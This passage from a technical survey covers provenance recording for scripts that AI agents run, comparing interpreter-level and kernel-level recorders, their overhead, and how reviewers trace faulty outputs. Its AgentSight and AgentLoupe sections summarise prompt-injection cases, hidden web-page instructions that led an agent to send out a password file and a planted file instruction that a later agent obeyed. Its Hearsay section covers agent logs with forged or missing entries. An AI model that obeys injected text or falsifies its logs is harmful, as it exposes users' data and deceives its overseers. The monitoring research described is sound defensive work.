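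The row on false links describes what each method should do in principle. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, but proposed testing it in future work on programs with known dependencies. The table therefore supports the claim that finer methods can be very slow, but it doesn't establish how many false links each one removes.

UnixBench also has no Python or R tests. Its two tests closest to an agent's work use a shell script to call ordinary Unix programs that process a data file. `strace` made these about three times slower, LLVMTrace at most 1.7 times slower, and DataTracker roughly 1,500 times slower. Running Python under LLVMTrace would require recompiling the interpreter, and the trace would list the interpreter's internal C functions. For line 12 of the example, it would contain the function that subtracts one number object from another, but not the name `net`. A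 recorder such as noWorkflow does for a Python script what LLVMTrace does for a compiled program, but it works in an entirely different way, so LLVMTrace's speed doesn't predict how fast it would be.

The compile-time approach goes back to Tariq, Ali and Gehani (2012), in *Towards Automated Collection of Application-Level Data Provenance*. Recording inside the process, instead of treating the process as one entity, eliminated some false links. But the more detailed record took more resources to store and query, so they let users declare in advance what interested them and discarded the rest. Choosing in advance is harder for an agent's script, because the reviewer often learns which value matters only after something has gone wrong.

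### Following individual bytes

The most direct evidence on false links comes from tests of DataTracker. *Looking Inside the Black-Box* (Stamatogiannakis, Groth and Bos, 2014) describes running it on small programs whose behaviour could be checked by reading the code. One program converted several files to upper case. A system-level recorder would have linked every output to every input, but DataTracker linked each output only to its own source. Another program supposedly extracted web addresses from a file but always wrote the same built-in address. The input happened to contain that address, so comparing the contents of the two files would have suggested a link, but DataTracker correctly recorded none.

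Another test searched four of Aesop's fables for the word "lion", which appeared in two of them. DataTracker linked the output to those two files only. Whether links to the other two fables would have been false depends on the definition of provenance. No text from them reached the output, but adding the word "lion" to either one would have changed it. In the terms Zhao proposed for library functions, these two fables influenced the output indirectly.

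Tracking bytes has a known weakness. Marks move when a program copies or combines data, but not when data only decides which branch runs or which lookup-table entry the program uses. In a short test on simple Python scripts, DataTracker found the right links between files but got some byte ranges wrong. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues attribute these errors to data that influenced the output without being copied or combined into it. DataTracker was also particularly slow, because it marks the script itself as data too.

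The example script would be a good further test of DataTracker. The product names in `net.csv` are copies of text from `sales.csv`, so their marks should survive. `returns.csv` contributes only through the subtraction, and Python has to turn the result back into text before writing it. If a branch or lookup table in this conversion drops the marks, DataTracker could miss the link from `returns.csv`. noWorkflow 2 avoids the problem because it records the subtraction as a step in the script and doesn't depend on how Python carries it out.

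### Finer does not mean more complete

It would be natural to assume that a record of every variable must contain everything in a record of files, and more. The `gzip` call is a counterexample. A trace could list every value on every line of the script and still not show that `old.csv` had disappeared. Detail and coverage are separate properties, and language-level capture has less coverage in several common situations:

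| What happened | Script trace | Operating-system graph |
|---|---|---|
| A child process changed a file | The command and what it returned | The child process and its files |
| A compiled library opened a file | The call into the library, perhaps without the file | The file, unless the recorder misses that kind of access |
| An R script used a file that Python wrote | Nothing about the R script without a recorder for R | Both processes and the shared file |
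| A request changed a remote database | The request and the reply | A connection to the server |
| A setting decided which branch ran | Often no link from the setting to the result | A possible link from the settings file |

Neither record shows what happened on the remote server. For the database, the reviewer would need the server's own log.

Influence through branches deserves more attention than it usually gets, because agents often put options in a settings file. Suppose the agent had replaced line 12 with this:

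```python
if settings["subtract_returns"]:
    net = [[s[0], float(s[1]) - float(r[1])] for s, r in zip(sales, returns)]
else:
    net = sales
```

Changing one word in the settings file could change every figure in `net.csv`. A trace built only from the values that went into `net` would not link the two files. The operating-system graph would include a possible link, because Python read the settings before it wrote the result. Inferring links from that order also produces false ones, but this link is real.

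The two records can also disagree about whether a code change makes an output out of date. *Provenance Integration Requires Reconciliation* (Angelino, Braun and colleagues) compares PASS with StarFlow, which records dependencies between Python functions and data files. In the paper's example, a script defines a function, `compare`, but never uses it. If someone edits `compare`, StarFlow can determine that the output is still current, while PASS records only that the source file has changed and so treats the output as out of date. If someone updates the external `stats` library, PASS detects the change, but StarFlow wrongly treats the output as current because it doesn't track external libraries.

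Operating-system recorders also have gaps, which differ from tool to tool. Agent-Warden models six operations (starting a process, replacing its program, exiting, reading, writing and renaming) but not deletion. It would record `gzip` reading `old.csv` and writing `old.csv.gz`, but not deleting `old.csv`. It also misses files that a program accesses by mapping them into memory, as data libraries commonly do. Anyone who wants the system record to explain missing files should check that the recorder logs deletions.

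### Linking kernel events to model requests

Someone reviewing an agent may also want to know which model response led to a system event. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder that connects the two without changing the agent. Agents normally encrypt their traffic to and from the model, so AgentSight attaches to the encryption library and copies the text before encryption or after decryption. At the same time, it records when the agent or any of its descendants starts a program, opens a file or makes a network connection.

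AgentSight then looks for evidence that a response caused an event. The process must descend from the agent, the event should follow the response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and a file name, web address or command in the response may match one in the event. A second language model reads the combined record and writes an assessment.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running each task three times. AgentSight increased the time needed to study a code repository by 3.4%, to write code by 4.9% and to compile a project by 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. In one case study, a web page contained hidden instructions that led an agent to send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model recognised the attack. The other two case studies involved an agent stuck repeating a failed search and a team of six agents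 that delayed each other. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight links an event to the wrong response.

The time window can miss work that happens later. An agent might write a script and schedule it with `cron`, the standard Unix program for timed jobs. When `cron` starts the script an hour later, the window has closed, and `cron` doesn't descend from the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each new model request a label and recording it for the processes, files and network sockets that the agent uses. A child process inherits its parent's label. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and a process that later opens the file normally receives it. The label therefore stays on the script file during the hour's wait and reaches the process that `cron` starts.

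Labels could easily spread to everything on the machine, so AgentLoupe creates a new one for each independent request. If the process has an older label, AgentLoupe records a link between the two but keeps them separate. It also does not replace a newer label with an older one.

Bao and colleagues ran a newer version of Claude Code on three similar tasks, five times each:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label spreading | AgentLoupe |
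|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The negative figure probably reflects ordinary variation between runs. AgentLoupe traced the delayed `cron` job to the model request that led to it. It also linked a session in which an agent wrote a malicious instruction into a file to a later session in which another agent obeyed it. Bao and colleagues built both cases themselves and say the rates of false and missed links have not been measured.

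For the example script, either tool could link the Python and `gzip` processes to the model response that requested the run. Neither records what happens inside the interpreter. AgentLoupe would put the same label on `net.csv` and `rates_clean.csv`, because one process wrote both during one request. A reviewer could use the label to find the request, but would still need the script trace to learn which input supplied the numbers or which line of the script had removed a currency.

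### Reconciling the two records

A second record can fill gaps in the first and test its accuracy. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked the logs that agents' own software writes against a separate ledger of model calls and processes, kept outside that software. Entries found only in the ledger suggested omissions from the log, and entries found only in the log suggested fabrications. In one set of runs, the comparison detected 64 of the 66 alterations the researchers had made and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

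Reading the log alone was a poor substitute for comparing records. In another set of runs, a language model given only the log recognised 49% of altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. When Dai and colleagues made an agent's software write false entries and protect them with a chain of hashes, the chain still passed verification in all 28 runs, because verification detects only changes made to the log afterwards. The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted: in 19 of 28 runs, the log of SWE-agent, a widely used agent, lacked tool calls that the model had made.

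These results concern logs of tool calls, and nobody seems to have run the same test on script traces. The method should work for them too, provided that the agent's user account can't alter the system record. A reviewer, or a program working for one, could proceed as follows.

The first step is to match traces to processes. Each trace should contain the process number, the start time and the identifier of the tool call. The number alone isn't enough because Linux reuses process numbers, and a process in a container has a different number inside and outside it. Wong and Chen recommend passing identifiers down to the tool processes, as does *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026). Every Python or R process that belongs to a tool call should have one trace, and every trace should match a process in the operating system's record.

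The next step is to match the files by converting relative names to full paths and, where possible, using the number that the file system assigns to each file, which survives a rename on the same disk. However, many editors save a change by writing a temporary file and moving it over the original, which keeps the path but changes the number. It is therefore safer to keep a separate entry for the file in each record and join them with an explicit link, which Angelino and colleagues call a "stands-for" link. Unlike a dependency link, it claims only that two entries represent the same thing, and a reviewer can remove it if the match turns out to be wrong.

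The next step is to compare times. Within each process, the two records should show events in a compatible order, but their times needn't agree exactly. A write call may come well after the statement that produced the data because of the buffering described earlier. If the script trace links an output to an input that the process read only after its final write to that output, either the link is false or one of the records has the wrong times.

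A reviewer can compare file hashes to check whether both records concern the same contents. Kernel recorders generally log file accesses but not contents, so the agent's software should hash the files before and after each tool call, much as K-Dense BYOK does. The reviewer can then hash the copies saved with the script trace using the same algorithm. A matching hash is strong evidence of identical contents, but it doesn't establish which process wrote them, since two processes can write identical files.

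Most mismatches have an innocent explanation:

| Mismatch | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| An interpreter process has no trace | The run bypassed the recorder, or stopped before saving anything | The exact command and which installation it used |
| A trace has no process | The kernel recorder started late or lost events, or the trace came from another machine | The recorder's count of lost events, then the origin of the trace |
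| Only the system record has a file read | A compiled library opened the file, or the interpreter needed it for itself | The file's location and the libraries in the script |
| Only the script trace has a file write | The write failed, or the kernel recorder doesn't cover that kind of access | Whether the file exists and matches the saved copy |
| The final hash differs from the trace | Something changed the file after the recorder copied it | Later writes in the system record |
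| A file disappeared without a matching statement | A child process deleted or renamed it | Processes that the script started |

When the reviewer compares the links, one that both records support is the best evidence available that a file contributed to a result. If a link appears only in the operating-system graph, the reviewer has to make a judgement about the code. For `rates.csv` and `net.csv` in the original example, the trace covers every statement between loading and saving, and none of them connects the two, so the reviewer can discard the link. If the script had passed all its tables to an unfamiliar compiled library, or had a branch like the one on `settings`, it would be better to keep the link and mark it as possible.

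In the example, `gzip`, which line 16 runs, is the only process without a script trace. The script trace supplies the three true links for Python's files, and the operating-system graph supplies the link from `old.csv` to `old.csv.gz`. The links from the CSV inputs to `old.csv.gz` can also be removed, because the trace shows that line 16 passed `gzip` only a fixed file name.

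## Measuring and limiting the overhead

Every recorder slows the script down and leaves files behind. Time overhead is the time capture adds, divided by the time the run takes without it. If a script takes 2 seconds alone and 6 seconds with a recorder, the overhead is 4/2, or 200%. Many papers instead give the run time with the recorder divided by the run time without it, which here would be 3×. The two measures are easy to confuse when the numbers are small. For example, a result of 2.16× means an overhead of 116%.

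Storage overhead is the extra disk space that capture uses, divided by the size of the working folder after a run without capture. A script that reads a one-gigabyte file in that folder and writes one number would have a tiny storage overhead even with a large trace, so the trace's size in megabytes is worth reporting too.

### A measuring procedure

The basic method is to run a script several times on the same inputs with capture off, then several times at each detail level. Scripts that change files need extra care. The example script can't run twice in the same folder, because `old.csv` is gone after the first run, so each run needs a fresh copy. The following program makes one, assuming that a folder called `original` holds the script and its inputs:

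```python
import random, shutil, subprocess, time
from pathlib import Path

COMMANDS = {
    "off": ["python3", "script.py"],
    "on":  ["now", "run", "script.py"],
}
runs = list(COMMANDS) * 10
random.shuffle(runs)
for setting in runs:
    shutil.rmtree("work", ignore_errors=True)
    shutil.copytree("original", "work")
    start = time.perf_counter()
    subprocess.run(COMMANDS[setting], cwd="work", check=True)
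    seconds = time.perf_counter() - start
    size = sum(p.stat().st_size for p in Path("work").rglob("*") if p.is_file())
    print(setting, seconds, size)
```

Each additional detail level needs one more line in `COMMANDS`. The random order matters because the machine may be busy during part of the test, and because the operating system keeps recently used files in memory, which makes later runs faster. The median of the ten times is a better summary than the mean if one run was unusually slow. noWorkflow stores identical file contents only once, so repeated trials in one folder should need less space per trial than this program measures.

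Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors*, restricted each program to one processor core, replaced anything it fetched from the internet with a local copy, and repeated very short programs in a loop until they lasted about three seconds. The loop keeps start-up time from dominating the result. For agents, that would hide an important part of the overhead, because an agent may run dozens of short scripts, each with its own start-up time. Timing an empty script with and without the recorder measures the added start-up time separately.

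"Capture off" can also mean either that the recorder is absent or that it is installed but switched off. Pasquier and colleagues compared CamFlow, the Linux kernel recorder, with an unmodified kernel in some tests and with a kernel that contained CamFlow but had recording switched off in others. The second comparison leaves out any overhead that CamFlow adds when it isn't recording. A developer who attached a recorder through a start-up hook should remove the hook for the baseline runs.

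### RDataTracker on two scripts

*Using Introspection to Collect Provenance in R* reports a test on two scripts from Harvard Forest, a research site in Massachusetts. The Met script processes weather data and the Hydro script processes data from six water-monitoring stations. Both make tables and graphs for the site's web page. Lerner, Boose and Perez ran each combination of settings five times on saved input files. The data derivation graphs grew as follows:

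| Detail level | Met: procedure nodes | Met: data nodes | Met: edges | Hydro: procedure nodes | Hydro: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (top-level statements only) | 149 | 168 | 557 | 141 | 493 |
| 1 (one pass of each loop) | 199 | 186 | 663 | 296 | 913 |
| 2 (up to 10 passes) | 564 | 367 | 1,653 | 1,282 | 4,045 |
| 3 (all passes) | 18,270 | 6,306 | 25,928 | Unfinished | Unfinished |

One loop in the Met script runs 2,880 times, and level 3 records 2,870 more of those passes than level 2 does. If that loop accounts for nearly all of the 17,706 extra procedure nodes, each extra pass adds about six nodes.

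At level 3, the Met script took 678 seconds even without snapshots. The Hydro script had not finished after several hours, because its loops also call functions that the script defines, and each call adds more nodes. Lerner, Boose and Perez call this slowdown unacceptable. They show the running times without capture only on a graph, so the exact slowdown for the Met script can't be calculated. But dividing its 678 seconds by its 18,270 procedure nodes shows that capture took at most about 37 milliseconds per node on average. R can add two numbers in a tiny fraction of that time.

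Limiting each snapshot to 10 kilobytes gave nearly the same running time and disk use as saving none. Larger limits slowed the scripts and used much more space when a script kept changing a big table. For example, if a loop changed a 5-megabyte table 200 times, complete snapshots would take up a gigabyte, compared with 2 megabytes for 10-kilobyte snapshots.

These two scripts come from one site, and the paper warns against drawing broad conclusions from them. Both loop through tables row by row. An agent that writes R in the more common style, with one function call for a whole column, would produce a much smaller but less informative graph, since each call is a single node.

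### noWorkflow on eleven scripts

Hu, Joung and colleagues, in *Improving Data Scientist Efficiency with Provenance*, timed noWorkflow because their debugging tool, ProvBuild, relies on its traces. They searched Harvard's Dataverse, a public archive of research data, and downloaded 92 datasets that included Python code. Only 54 had both the scripts and the data, and only eleven scripts ran to completion. Five of the eleven give a good idea of the range (times are in seconds, and the last two columns are calculated from the others):

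| Lines of code | Without capture | Before the script starts | While it runs | Writing to the database | Total with capture | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 0.19 | 11.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 13.8 | 72× |
| 543 | 7.25 | 14.1 | 14.6 | 5.9 | 34.6 | 4.8× |
| 51 | 20.2 | 2.9 | 338 | 1,520 | 1,861 | 92× |
| 854 | 78.7 | 63.5 | 299 | 39.5 | 402 | 5.1× |
| 102 | 129 | 1.9 | 4,017 | 2,914 | 6,933 | 54× |

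Hu and colleagues report an increase ranging from 56% to a factor of about 30, counting only the time while the script runs. With preparation and database writing included, the eleven scripts took between 4.8 and 92 times as long, with a median of 51. The script in the last row went from about two minutes to nearly two hours.

A script's length is a poor predictor of its overhead. The 854-line script ran about five times slower, while the 51-line script ran 92 times slower, presumably because it repeated a few lines very often.

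These figures almost certainly describe version 1 in its finer mode, because the tests used Python 2.7 and ProvBuild needs links between variables. The default mode, which records only function calls, should be faster. Anyone planning to use version 2 will have to measure its overhead, which could be quite different because that version dropped both the tracer and the module search.

In four of the eleven scripts, writing to the SQLite database took longer than running the script with the tracer on. Hu and colleagues suggest keeping the trace in memory and saving it at the end, as some other recorders do. However, a timeout could then lose an agent's whole trace. A compromise would be to append events to a plain text file during the run and load them into a database afterwards.

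Twelve volunteers had access to ProvBuild for a week. Five complained about the slow first run, but eleven said they would use it again because later runs were faster. An agent that keeps writing new scripts would have a slow first run for each one and seldom get the faster later runs.

A recorder built on `sys.monitoring` would have different overhead again. A test-coverage tool can turn events off after the first pass of a loop, but a recorder that logs every pass can't, so speed tests on coverage tools would understate the overhead of `sys.monitoring` for a full script trace. A fair comparison would time two versions of the same minimal recorder on the agent's scripts, one using `sys.settrace` and the other `sys.monitoring`.

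### Recorders below the interpreter

Grayson and colleagues found 45 operating-system recorders in earlier work and from experience, and tested five that run on an ordinary Linux kernel. Three of the five can also reproduce a run. CARE and ReproZip package the files that a program used so that someone can run it on another machine, and `rr` saves enough information to replay a run in a debugger. The table gives the time overhead:

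| Workload | `fsatrace` | CARE | `strace` | `rr` | ReproZip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python data-science scripts | 5% | 85% | 84% | 150% | 346% |
| Data-science notebooks | 4% | 15% | 32% | 20% | 174% |
| BLAST, a search for similar genetic sequences | 0% | 2% | 2% | 93% | 8% |
| Postmark, which handles many small files | 2% | 231% | 650% | 259% | 1,733% |
| Copying files with `cp` | 37% | 641% | 380% | 232% | 5,791% |

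The `strace` figures are for a light setting that logs when a program opens a file but not each read and write. `fsatrace` is fast because it doesn't stop the program at each system call, but instead replaces the file functions in the standard C library with versions that also write to a log. But it doesn't record which programs start which others. For the example script, it could log the deletion of `old.csv` but not that Python had started `gzip`. Grayson and colleagues consider the other four too slow to leave on all the time.

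CamFlow runs inside the kernel and is much faster. Pasquier and colleagues measured an overhead of 2% for compiling Linux, 11% for Postmark, and between 4% and 22% for operations on redis, an in-memory database. On pybench, a test of basic Python operations, the overhead was under 1%. Individual system calls can slow down far more. Looking up a file's details took twice as long (0.78 microseconds instead of 0.39), but few programs spend much of their time doing that. AgentSight and AgentLoupe, more recent kernel recorders for agents, stayed under 10% in the tests described earlier.

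Kernel records also take up space. CamFlow produced 12.45 kilobytes for a single download of Google's front page. It writes in a wordy text format, and other researchers have compressed its graphs to 8% of their original size.

### Recording single operations

At the opposite extreme is the Java library in *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation*. CompProv records every arithmetic operation. The programmer first wraps each input number in an object that also holds a name and any notes about its source. When the program combines two wrapped numbers, CompProv creates a new wrapped number for the result and logs the operation, its inputs and the time. If line 12 of the example were in Java, the first product would produce roughly this record:

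```
i_1    120    sales, apples
i_2    5      returns, apples
o_3    115    result of subtract(i_1, i_2)
```

CompProv saves the whole graph as a JSON file, so an auditor can repeat the arithmetic without the original program, or change an input and see how the result changes. In one case study, Abramyan, Ala'anzy and Saeed used CompProv to reconstruct a published measurement of a small metal block. Seven of the thirteen inputs were missing from the publication. Each value they assumed or back-calculated is a labelled entry in the graph, so a reader can tell which parts of the result depend on those values.

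One test measured the overhead of provenance capture with a program that estimates π from random points. The median time per thousand operations rose about tenfold, from 0.69 to 7.34 milliseconds, and the record took up 6.2 megabytes. Adding a feature called folding, which records one pass of a loop in full and only the input and result of every other pass, reduced the time to 4.04 milliseconds and the record to 2.5 megabytes. A reviewer who needs the steps inside a particular pass can repeat it from its saved input if the calculation always gives the same answer and changes nothing outside itself.

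The folded record still grows with every pass and reached about 550 megabytes after 250,000 passes. Abramyan and colleagues say that full recording is impractical for simulations with millions of passes. All three case studies were small, and nobody has yet shown that the design works in Python. An agent would also have to wrap its own inputs, so coverage would depend on how it wrote the script.

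The paper's comparison of tools lists noWorkflow's overhead as not burdensome. This is the noWorkflow developers' own description, given without a figure, and Hu and colleagues' measurements contradict it for the finer mode of version 1.

### Why these numbers don't make a ranking

It would be tempting to set noWorkflow's median of 51 times beside CamFlow's 1% and conclude that kernel recorders are thousands of times cheaper. But the workloads were different, and the overhead of any recorder depends heavily on the workload. A rough formula is:

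```
overhead = (start-up cost + recorded events × cost per event) / time without capture
```

For a recorder inside the interpreter, the events are lines, calls or expressions. For one in the kernel, they are system calls. The following made-up scripts each take one minute without capture. The language-level recorder needs 10 microseconds per line, the kernel recorder needs 1 microsecond per system call, and neither has a start-up cost:

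| Script | Lines executed | System calls | Language-level overhead | Kernel overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up numbers in a Python loop | 600 million | 1,000 | 10,000% | About 0% |
| Copies many small files | 600,000 | 3 million | 10% | 5% |
| Makes one long call to NumPy | 10 | 1,000 | About 0% | About 0% |

The recorders were the same in every row. The language-level recorder's overhead would seem prohibitive to someone who tested it only on the first script and negligible to someone who tested it only on the third.

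CompProv's results show the effect of the last term in the formula. A second test program did heavier calculations on each pass. With folding, CompProv added about 3.3 milliseconds per thousand operations to both programs. That made the π program nearly six times slower but the heavier one only about twice as slow, because the heavier one already took longer without CompProv.

Overhead figures from different papers differ for further reasons. Pasquier and colleagues point out that the machines in studies of kernel recorders ranged from a 500-megahertz Pentium 3 to a dual-processor server, and that newer recorders tend to capture more, which adds overhead. Averaging doesn't solve the problem either. Grayson and colleagues found that when a workload's system calls and similar features are a mixture of two other workloads', its running time with a recorder isn't necessarily the same mixture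 of their running times.

The Postmark figures come closest to a direct comparison, with 650% overhead for `strace` and 11% for CamFlow. The machines and settings differed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that recording inside the kernel adds much less overhead than stopping the program at each call. Ranking the recorders for agents would require running each one on the same agent-written scripts on the same machine. The measuring program above can do that with one more command for each recorder.

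### The effect on an agent's turn

A developer usually cares more about how much longer the agent takes than about how much slower a script runs. Suppose that a turn consists of one 20-second model call and one script, and that capture triples the script's running time.

| | 2-second script | 10-minute script |
|---|---|---|
| Turn without capture | 20 + 2 = 22 s | 20 + 600 = 620 s |
| Turn with capture | 20 + 6 = 26 s | 20 + 1,800 = 1,820 s |
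| Increase | 4/22 = 18% | 1,200/620 = 194% |

Provenance capture lengthens an agent's turn by the script's percentage overhead multiplied by the script's share of the turn's original duration. An overhead of 200% makes the turn 20% longer when the script takes up a tenth of it, but nearly 200% longer when a long script takes up almost all of it.

This favours short scripts as long as the recorder starts quickly. In Hu and colleagues' test, noWorkflow 1 increased the shortest script's running time from 0.19 to 13.75 seconds, mostly because 11 seconds passed before the script started. A turn that also includes a 20-second model call would take 67% longer. Forty such scripts in one session would add about nine minutes.

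Overhead can also change what the agent does. If the agent's software stops any command after two minutes, a 50-second script that takes three times as long with capture would never finish. The agent would see a timeout and might rewrite a working script. Before turning capture on, the developer should raise the time limit to allow for the measured slowdown.

Some of the recorder's work can wait until the script has finished. The machine that ran the script is often idle during the 20 seconds the model takes to produce its next response, and the recorder could use that time to load events into the database and compress snapshots. One of the eleven noWorkflow scripts needed 3.7 seconds of database writing, which would fit easily. Another needed more than an hour, so this only helps with small traces.

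### Settings that reduce the cost

Most ways of reducing overhead work by recording less:

| Setting | What it avoids | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| No recording inside functions | Every statement in the script's own functions | The line that produced a value, or even which input fed which output if all the code is in `main` |
| A limit on loop passes | Nearly all the nodes from long loops | A fault that first appears after the limit |
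| A limit on snapshot size | Repeated copies of large tables | Bad values past the cutoff |
| Recording only chosen functions | Small helper functions that run thousands of times | Links that pass through the other functions |
| Filters in a kernel recorder | Events of a chosen type | Whatever those events would have explained |

The loop limit is usually the first option to try. Stopping the recording after ten passes reduced the Met script's graph from 18,270 procedure nodes to 564. But the risk is considerable, because data often goes wrong in one odd row far down a file. CompProv's folding suggests that other recorders could log the input and result of every pass but record the steps within only the first few. A reviewer could then find the pass where the result first looked wrong.

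Choosing which functions to record requires some knowledge of the script. If someone turned off recording inside `load` in the example, the trace might show the value of `sales` without linking it to `sales.csv`. In 2023, UCSC OSPO listed a partial remedy among its project ideas for noWorkflow. Users would state the general dependencies of any code that noWorkflow skips, such as that the result of `load` depends on the file named in its argument. A developer could write these rules once for the functions an agent uses most, but a wrong rule would add a false link or remove a true one.

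Recording only what a particular purpose needs can greatly reduce overhead. According to Hu and colleagues, rdtLite's developers showed that capturing just the detail a tool like ProvBuild needs cuts it by roughly half.

Filters in a kernel recorder involve the same trade-off. Ignoring directories and permission checks reduced the data CamFlow produced for the Google download by 20% and cut its overhead on Postmark from 11% to 6%. CamFlow can also start from one file and track only what receives information from it. This works well for finding everything that a faulty input affected, but badly for finding everything that contributed to a result, because CamFlow doesn't track the other inputs.

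File copying is the only area where a recorder can save time without losing anything. As Grayson and colleagues point out, if the script only reads a file, the recorder can wait to copy it until just before something changes it, and it doesn't need to copy a newly written file while the original stays intact. At every detail level, the recorder should still copy files that a script is about to overwrite, because no later step can recreate the old contents.

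### Running the script again with more detail

One way to reduce overhead is to record little at first and rerun the script with detailed tracing only if someone has a question. The rerun is useful only if it repeats the original run, so it needs the same script, inputs, library versions and settings, all restored to a separate folder. The reviewer can then compare the hashes of the output files with those from the first run. If they match, the detailed trace is good evidence about the original run. Otherwise the two runs differed, and the reviewer has to find out why before using the trace.

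The outputs may differ because the script used random numbers, the current date, or data from a website that has since changed. A less obvious cause is that Python can order the strings in a set differently from run to run, so a script that loops over a set of product names may write the same rows in a different order. Setting the random seed and the `PYTHONHASHSEED` environment variable before the first run removes two of these causes with little overhead.

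Other scripts produce the same output from the same input but aren't safe to rerun in place. Suppose an agent's script raises every price in `prices.csv` by 5% and saves the result under the same name. A price of 100 becomes 105 after the first run and 110.25 after the second. With a copy of the original file, the reviewer can rerun the script elsewhere and get 105 again. A copy doesn't help if the script sent emails, charged a customer or deleted records from a remote database. Cutting off the network would stop the script from doing these things again, but it would then probably fail with an error before reaching the part the reviewer wants to check.

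These scripts need to be recorded in full detail the first time they run. Before each run, the agent's software could search the script's text for calls that use the network, delete files, start other programs or generate random numbers, and raise the detail level if it finds any. This search would miss calls inside libraries, so the software should also record more detail when a script uses an unfamiliar library.

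`rr` offers another way to examine an unrepeatable run. It saves the response to each system call, including requests for the time and random numbers, and reuses those responses during replay. The replay therefore follows the same path and shouldn't send the emails again. The overhead on Grayson and colleagues' Python scripts was 150%, well below noWorkflow's figures, though on different workloads. A reviewer couldn't simply add noWorkflow to the replay, because noWorkflow would make system calls that the original run never made. But the reviewer could stop the replay in a debugger when a file changed and inspect the interpreter's memory.

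## Reading the trace and reversing a change

Suppose an agent ran the example script yesterday as trial 1 and again today as trial 2, both times with noWorkflow's finer mode on. A reviewer opens `net.csv` and finds net sales of −370 for pears. That looks wrong, because a shop is unlikely to have taken back more pears than it sold. The reviewer has to find where the number went wrong and what else it affected before deciding what to restore.

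### Back to the source

The dependency links lead from `net.csv` to line 14, then to `net` on line 12, and from there to `sales` and `returns`. The trace also holds the values, so the reviewer can look for the earliest one that is wrong:

| Place in the trace | Value for pears |
|---|---|
| `net.csv`, written on line 14 | −370 |
| `net`, computed on line 12 | −370 |
| `sales`, loaded on line 9 | 80 |
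| `returns`, loaded on line 10 | 450 |

The subtraction on line 12 is correct, since 80 − 450 is −370. Line 10 loaded 450 as the quantity of returns, and noWorkflow's saved copy of `returns.csv` contains the same figure, so the fault is in the file. The shop's paper records give 45, and someone typed an extra zero. If `returns` had held 45, the reviewer would have looked for the mistake on line 12 instead.

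noWorkflow can draw this path with `now dataflow 2 | dot -Tpng -o trial2.png`, where `dot` is part of Graphviz, a free program for drawing graphs. Each variable and function call is labelled with its line number. The part of the graph behind `net.csv` would look roughly like this:

```
sales.csv                ->  9 load    ->  9 sales
returns.csv              ->  10 load   ->  10 returns
9 sales, 10 returns      ->  12 net
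12 net                   ->  14 save   ->  net.csv
```

A reviewer who only wants the names of the input files can use a query instead. The command `now export 2` turns the trial into facts for Prolog, a programming language built around logical queries. Murta and colleagues supply some ready-made rules, including one for files that may have influenced another file:

```prolog
?- access_influence(2, File, 'net.csv').
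```

For trial 2, this should return `sales.csv` and `returns.csv` but not `rates.csv`.

Prolog suits this kind of question because lineage has no fixed number of steps. `net.csv` may depend on one value, which depends on another, and so on. Two lines of Prolog cover a path of any length:

```prolog
came_from(X, Y) :- dependency(2, _, X, Y).
came_from(X, Y) :- dependency(2, _, X, Z), came_from(Z, Y).
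```

The first line finds everything that X used directly. The second goes one step back from X and repeats the search from there. Hu and colleagues report that noWorkflow's graphs can contain cycles, which could make this rule run forever. In SWI-Prolog, a widely used version of Prolog, adding the line `:- table came_from/2.` prevents the endless run.

### Comparing the two trials

Yesterday's `net.csv` was right, so the reviewer could also have started by asking what changed overnight. The command `now diff 1 2` compares the trials' parameters, durations, modules and environment variables. As Murta and colleagues describe it, the command doesn't compare the contents of input files. But noWorkflow keeps file hashes in its SQLite database, so a short SQL query can do that:

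```sql
SELECT trial_id, content_hash_before
FROM file_access
WHERE name = 'returns.csv' AND trial_id IN (1, 2);
```

Table and column names may differ between versions, and `now schema sql` shows the current ones. If the two hashes differ, the reviewer can compare the saved copies and find the line where 45 became 450. If the hashes match, a library update or an edit to the script is a more likely cause.

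The command `now vis` also starts a web page that shows the history of trials and overlays the function calls of one trial on those of another. The overlay helps when an agent has rewritten the script between runs. In Murta and colleagues' example, a scientist adds a third year of rainfall data, and the combined graph contains one extra call to the function that sums rain by month.

The R package provExplainR does much the same for two runs recorded with rdtLite. It lists differences in the scripts, input files, library versions and computing environment. It needs both traces, so rdtLite must run with `overwrite = FALSE`. It doesn't identify the statement where the runs first diverged, although Lerner and colleagues plan to add this.

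### Forward to everything affected

The forward links from `returns.csv` lead to `returns`, `net` and `net.csv`, but not to `rates_clean.csv`, so the reviewer can leave that file alone.

With the R version of the script, the reviewer would use provDebugR, a package that answers questions about a recorded run. The command `debug.lineage("returns", forward = TRUE)` would print something like this:

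```
Var returns
    2:   returns <- read.csv("returns.csv", header = FALSE)
    4:   net <- data.frame(sales$V1, sales$V2 - returns$V2)
    6:   write.csv(net, "net.csv", row.names = FALSE)
```

`debug.line(4)` prints the values that line 4 used and produced, and `debug.state(4)` prints the value of every variable after line 4. These commands read the trace instead of rerunning the script, which helps if the script gives different results each time. But rdtLite saves no tables by default, so someone has to raise its snapshot limit before the run.

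`debug.type.changes` looks for variables that changed type or length. Lerner and colleagues demonstrate it on a script that stops at `if (x == 2)` because `x` holds ten numbers instead of one. The mistake is in an earlier line, `x <- x + y`, which added a list of ten numbers to `x`. The command finds that line without the user having to guess which variable to inspect. Agents' scripts could well contain mistakes of this kind, since R allows the assignment without an error or warning.

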